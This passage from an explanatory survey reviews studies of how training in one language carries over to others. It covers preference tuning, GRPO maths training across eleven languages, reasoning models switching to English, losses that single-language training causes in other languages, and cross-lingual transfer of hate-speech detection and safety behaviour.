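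These models trained on text they had written themselves in the target languages, and only the preferences came from English. One comparison comes closer to English-only training because it used only English prompts and answers. Structured scores rose by an average of 0.4 points across the six other languages, compared with 0.9 when the prompts and answers were in the target language. The advantage of target-language data came entirely from Italian, and without Italian, English data did slightly better (0.6 against 0.3).

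The evidence for better open-ended answers is weaker. The judge and the reward model both belong to the Qwen family, so the judge may favor the same qualities that the tuned model was trained to produce. With a Mistral judge, the margins shrank, and a smaller tuned model, with three billion parameters, lost to its original version in English and Danish. Zhang and colleagues used no human raters. They also tested only European languages in the Latin script, so the study doesn't show whether a reward model trained on English preferences would rank answers well in Telugu.

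### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can train a model without any example answers to imitate. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version of the method, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. With eight attempts that earn rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>8</sub>, a simple form of the training signal for attempt *i* is

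$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

Training makes attempts with a positive signal more likely and attempts with a negative signal less likely. The formula doesn't depend on the language of the attempt, and a program can check a number in text of any language.

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems in one language at a time and tested it on MGSM in ten languages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

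| Training | English | German | Bengali | Swahili | Ten-language average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 33.5 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 31.8 |
| Imitation, English | 64.7 | 50.7 | 26.2 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Imitation, German | 63.9 | 57.5 | 28.8 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| Reinforcement, English | 85.8 | 70.8 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 62.7 |
| Reinforcement, German | 91.0 | 80.5 | 63.3 | 15.9 | 71.5 |

Reinforcement learning did much better than imitation in nearly every language, and training on German problems worked better than training on English ones. But the model trained on German also beat the model trained on English at English problems, which better transfer to other languages can't explain. The English training run may have been weak. Huang and colleagues tested each model six times, which measures variation in its answers but not between training runs. With a second model, SmolLM3, German training again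 gave the better average (69.9 against 64.6), while English training was better for English.

Swahili scores hardly improved under any condition, and the best were 15.9% with Qwen2.5 and 20.7% with SmolLM3. Reinforcement learning can improve problem solving in a language the model already handles, but it can't do much for one that pretraining barely covered.

### Eleven training languages and nine models

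Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far of the choice of training language in *GRPO Beyond English*. They trained nine models of one to eight billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families, on each of 11 languages separately and on all 11 together. A program generated the problems, which included arithmetic, logic puzzles and games, and made them harder once a model solved more than 70% of its recent attempts. The models were tested on new problems of the same types.

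Their reward gave 1 point for a correct answer, plus 0.5 if the output was in the right format and 0.5 if the working was in a chosen language. A wrong answer earned nothing. In most runs the chosen language was English, whatever the language of the problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Swahili problem, all in the right format. Two are correct with English working and earn 2 points each, one is correct with Swahili working and earns 1.5, and five are wrong. The average is 5.5 / 8 = 0.69, and subtracting it from each reward gives training signals of +1.31, +0.81 and −0.69. Training favours all three correct attempts, but the English ones most.

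The table shows the gain in percentage points, averaged across the nine models, for some of the languages. Rows are training languages and columns are test languages.

| Trained on | English | Spanish | Chinese | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 22.7 | 20.5 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 27.5 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| Chinese | 22.4 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 20.3 | 18.3 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
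| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 18.7 | 32.2 |
| All 11 languages | 23.8 | 24.2 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 20.7 |

Training on any of the languages improved results on all of them, and results on each language were best when the model was trained on that language. As with encoders, English was a good source language but rarely the best. On the nine languages other than English and Spanish, training on Spanish produced gains about 1.6 points larger than training on English.

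Transfer was weakest for Swahili. Training on Swahili raised the Swahili score by 32.2 points. Training on Telugu, the next-best single language, raised it by 20.5, and training on English raised it by 17.3, the least of all 11 languages. English training therefore produced 54% of the gain from Swahili training, compared with 85% for French.

Much of Swahili training's advantage seems to come from practice with the wording of these problems. The program builds each type of problem from a template, so a model trained in Swahili reads the same Swahili phrases many times with different numbers. On 30 types of problem that Dobler and colleagues held back from training, Swahili training raised the Swahili score by 7.4 points and English training raised it by 5.9. Gains were smaller in every language because those problems are harder and some depend on English words, but English training now recovered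 about 80% of the gain from Swahili training.

Transfer was almost complete on ordinary maths problems, none of which the models had trained on. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model gained 49.9 points on easy problems in its training language and 49.3 in other languages.

### Does the skill transfer, or does the model switch to English?

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they usually write it in English whatever the language of the question. Such a model can answer a Swahili maths question without being able to do maths in Swahili. It turns the question into English, solves it, and writes the result in Swahili, which amounts to doing translate-test by itself. Its Swahili score can therefore rise after English training even if none of its skills have become language-neutral.

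Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested how much of the gap between languages comes from misreading the question. They started the model's reasoning with the official English version of each problem and let it continue. On easy maths problems, this raised the Swahili accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, from 29.3% to 88.0%. Its English accuracy was about 95% either way. Across five models and ten languages, reasoning scores correlated strongly (0.951) with how well a model translated the language into English.

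The 88.0% doesn't measure ability in Swahili, since a model that knew no Swahili could work from the English text it was given. The experiment does show that Qwen3-4B could do the maths but often couldn't understand the question. Kang and colleagues then trained a detector to flag likely misreadings and supplied translations only for those questions. Translating about a fifth of the questions in this way raised the ten-language average from 81.1% to 88.0%, and translating all of them gave 89.4%.

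Translation errors cause a large share of the remaining mistakes. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) used a language model to inspect the wrong answers that QwQ-32B, a larger Qwen reasoning model, gave when reasoning in English. On MGSM, it attributed 77% of the errors in low-resource languages to mistranslation, compared with 30% in high-resource ones.

Reasoning in the question's own language would avoid these errors, but models are much worse at it in low-resource languages. In *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), models answered English maths questions while writing their reasoning in another language. Accuracy averaged 44.5% when they reasoned in high-resource languages and 2.0% in low-resource ones. When the question was in a low-resource language and the reasoning in English, accuracy was 29.2%. Reading Swahili is thus only part of the difficulty, and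 tests that let models reason in English don't measure the rest. Models can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. *Beg to Differ* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 80% in high-resource languages to 70% in low-resource ones, while the agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer fell by more than half.

When Dobler and colleagues rewarded models for working in the language of the question, 94.9% of attempts at questions in a model's training language used that language. Accuracy on the training languages was slightly lower than when they rewarded working in English, by 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model, with the largest gaps for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. But they gave the question-language reward only to models that already used the language in at least 2.5% of their attempts, so the averages leave out many of the hardest cases.

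Transfer also occurred when models didn't reason in English. On languages outside their training, models rewarded for using the question's language wrote in their training language 51% of the time, in the question's language 35%, and in English just 9%. In the smallest Qwen3 base model, training on Spanish problems with reasoning written in Spanish raised scores across 14 languages by an average of 33.6 points, compared with 32.6 for English problems with English reasoning. Switching to English can't explain that result. The model may still rely on English internally, as the middle layers of some models seem to, but it evidently doesn't have to write in English for the skill to transfer.

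Switching to English matters much more for low-resource languages. On Telugu problems, the same model gained 27.9 points on average when the reward favoured working in Telugu and 34.6 when it favoured working in English. The most likely explanation is that the model can use a skill learned in English directly in languages it writes well, but mostly through translation in languages it writes badly.

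A model can solve maths problems in a language such as Swahili long before it can write the language well, which limits what a translated maths test can show. Skorobogat and colleagues compared three large open models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models' scores on competition maths translated into other languages tracked their scores on English competition maths (a rank correlation of 0.94) but had almost no relation to user ratings (−0.09). These correlations rest on only six data points, and three are variants of the other three. But when the same kind of model translated passages from English into another language and back, quality scores were above 88 out of 100 for high-resource languages and below 50 for low-resource ones. The usual threshold for a usable translation is 80.

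### Training in one language can damage another

Average gains can also hide large losses. Dobler and colleagues further trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been post-trained. Its score on easy maths barely changed, but its score on hard maths fell by 15.7 points in the training language and 20.7 points in other languages, averaged over the 11 single-language runs. The version without earlier post-training gained 14 points on hard maths in both the training language and other languages, but it had started from a much lower score and so had less to lose.

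Training on English problems was the least likely to damage skills that a model already had, although English was seldom the source that transferred the most. English training caused only small losses on hard maths on average, while training on all 11 languages, with a smaller share of English problems, still caused substantial losses in some models.

Some losses occurred only with particular combinations of model and training language. Post-trained Qwen3 models did far worse on tasks with English content after training on Swahili or Telugu, but not after training on any other language. They kept their performance on the same tasks in the training language. Rewarding reasoning in Swahili hurt the one-billion-parameter Gemma model on easy maths but not the four-billion-parameter one, while rewarding reasoning in Bengali hurt the larger model but not the smaller. Dobler and colleagues ran each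 combination only once, so the Gemma results could be due to chance. The Qwen3 pattern is less likely to be, because it appeared across a family of models and with two training languages.

A developer who tested only in English and the training language would miss many of these losses. Dobler and colleagues recommend testing on a broad set of languages and tasks. They also suggest that penalizing large departures from the original model might reduce the damage, though the gains would also be smaller.

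### Training on harmful content

There is less evidence on whether safety training carries over. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 650,000 English examples from 36 datasets of hate speech and other abuse, mostly to classify texts. In other languages, the fully trained model classified texts worse than the original model did. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset classified texts about as well as the original and generally did better on a set of targeted hate-speech tests. On those tests, the fully trained model did worst in Arabic and Hindi. It labelled harmless texts almost perfectly in every language but did poorly on slurs, which can't be learned from English examples.

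Detecting abuse is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. Raters gave Chirkova and Nikoulina's English-trained model 1.98 out of 2 for harmlessness in French, Portuguese and Russian, but most of the prompts were everyday requests, such as writing an email, on which almost any model would score well. Neither study measured whether a model that learned to refuse harmful requests in English also refuses them in a low-resource language. Safety behaviour learned in English can be less reliable in other languages, so developers need to test it in each language they intend to support.
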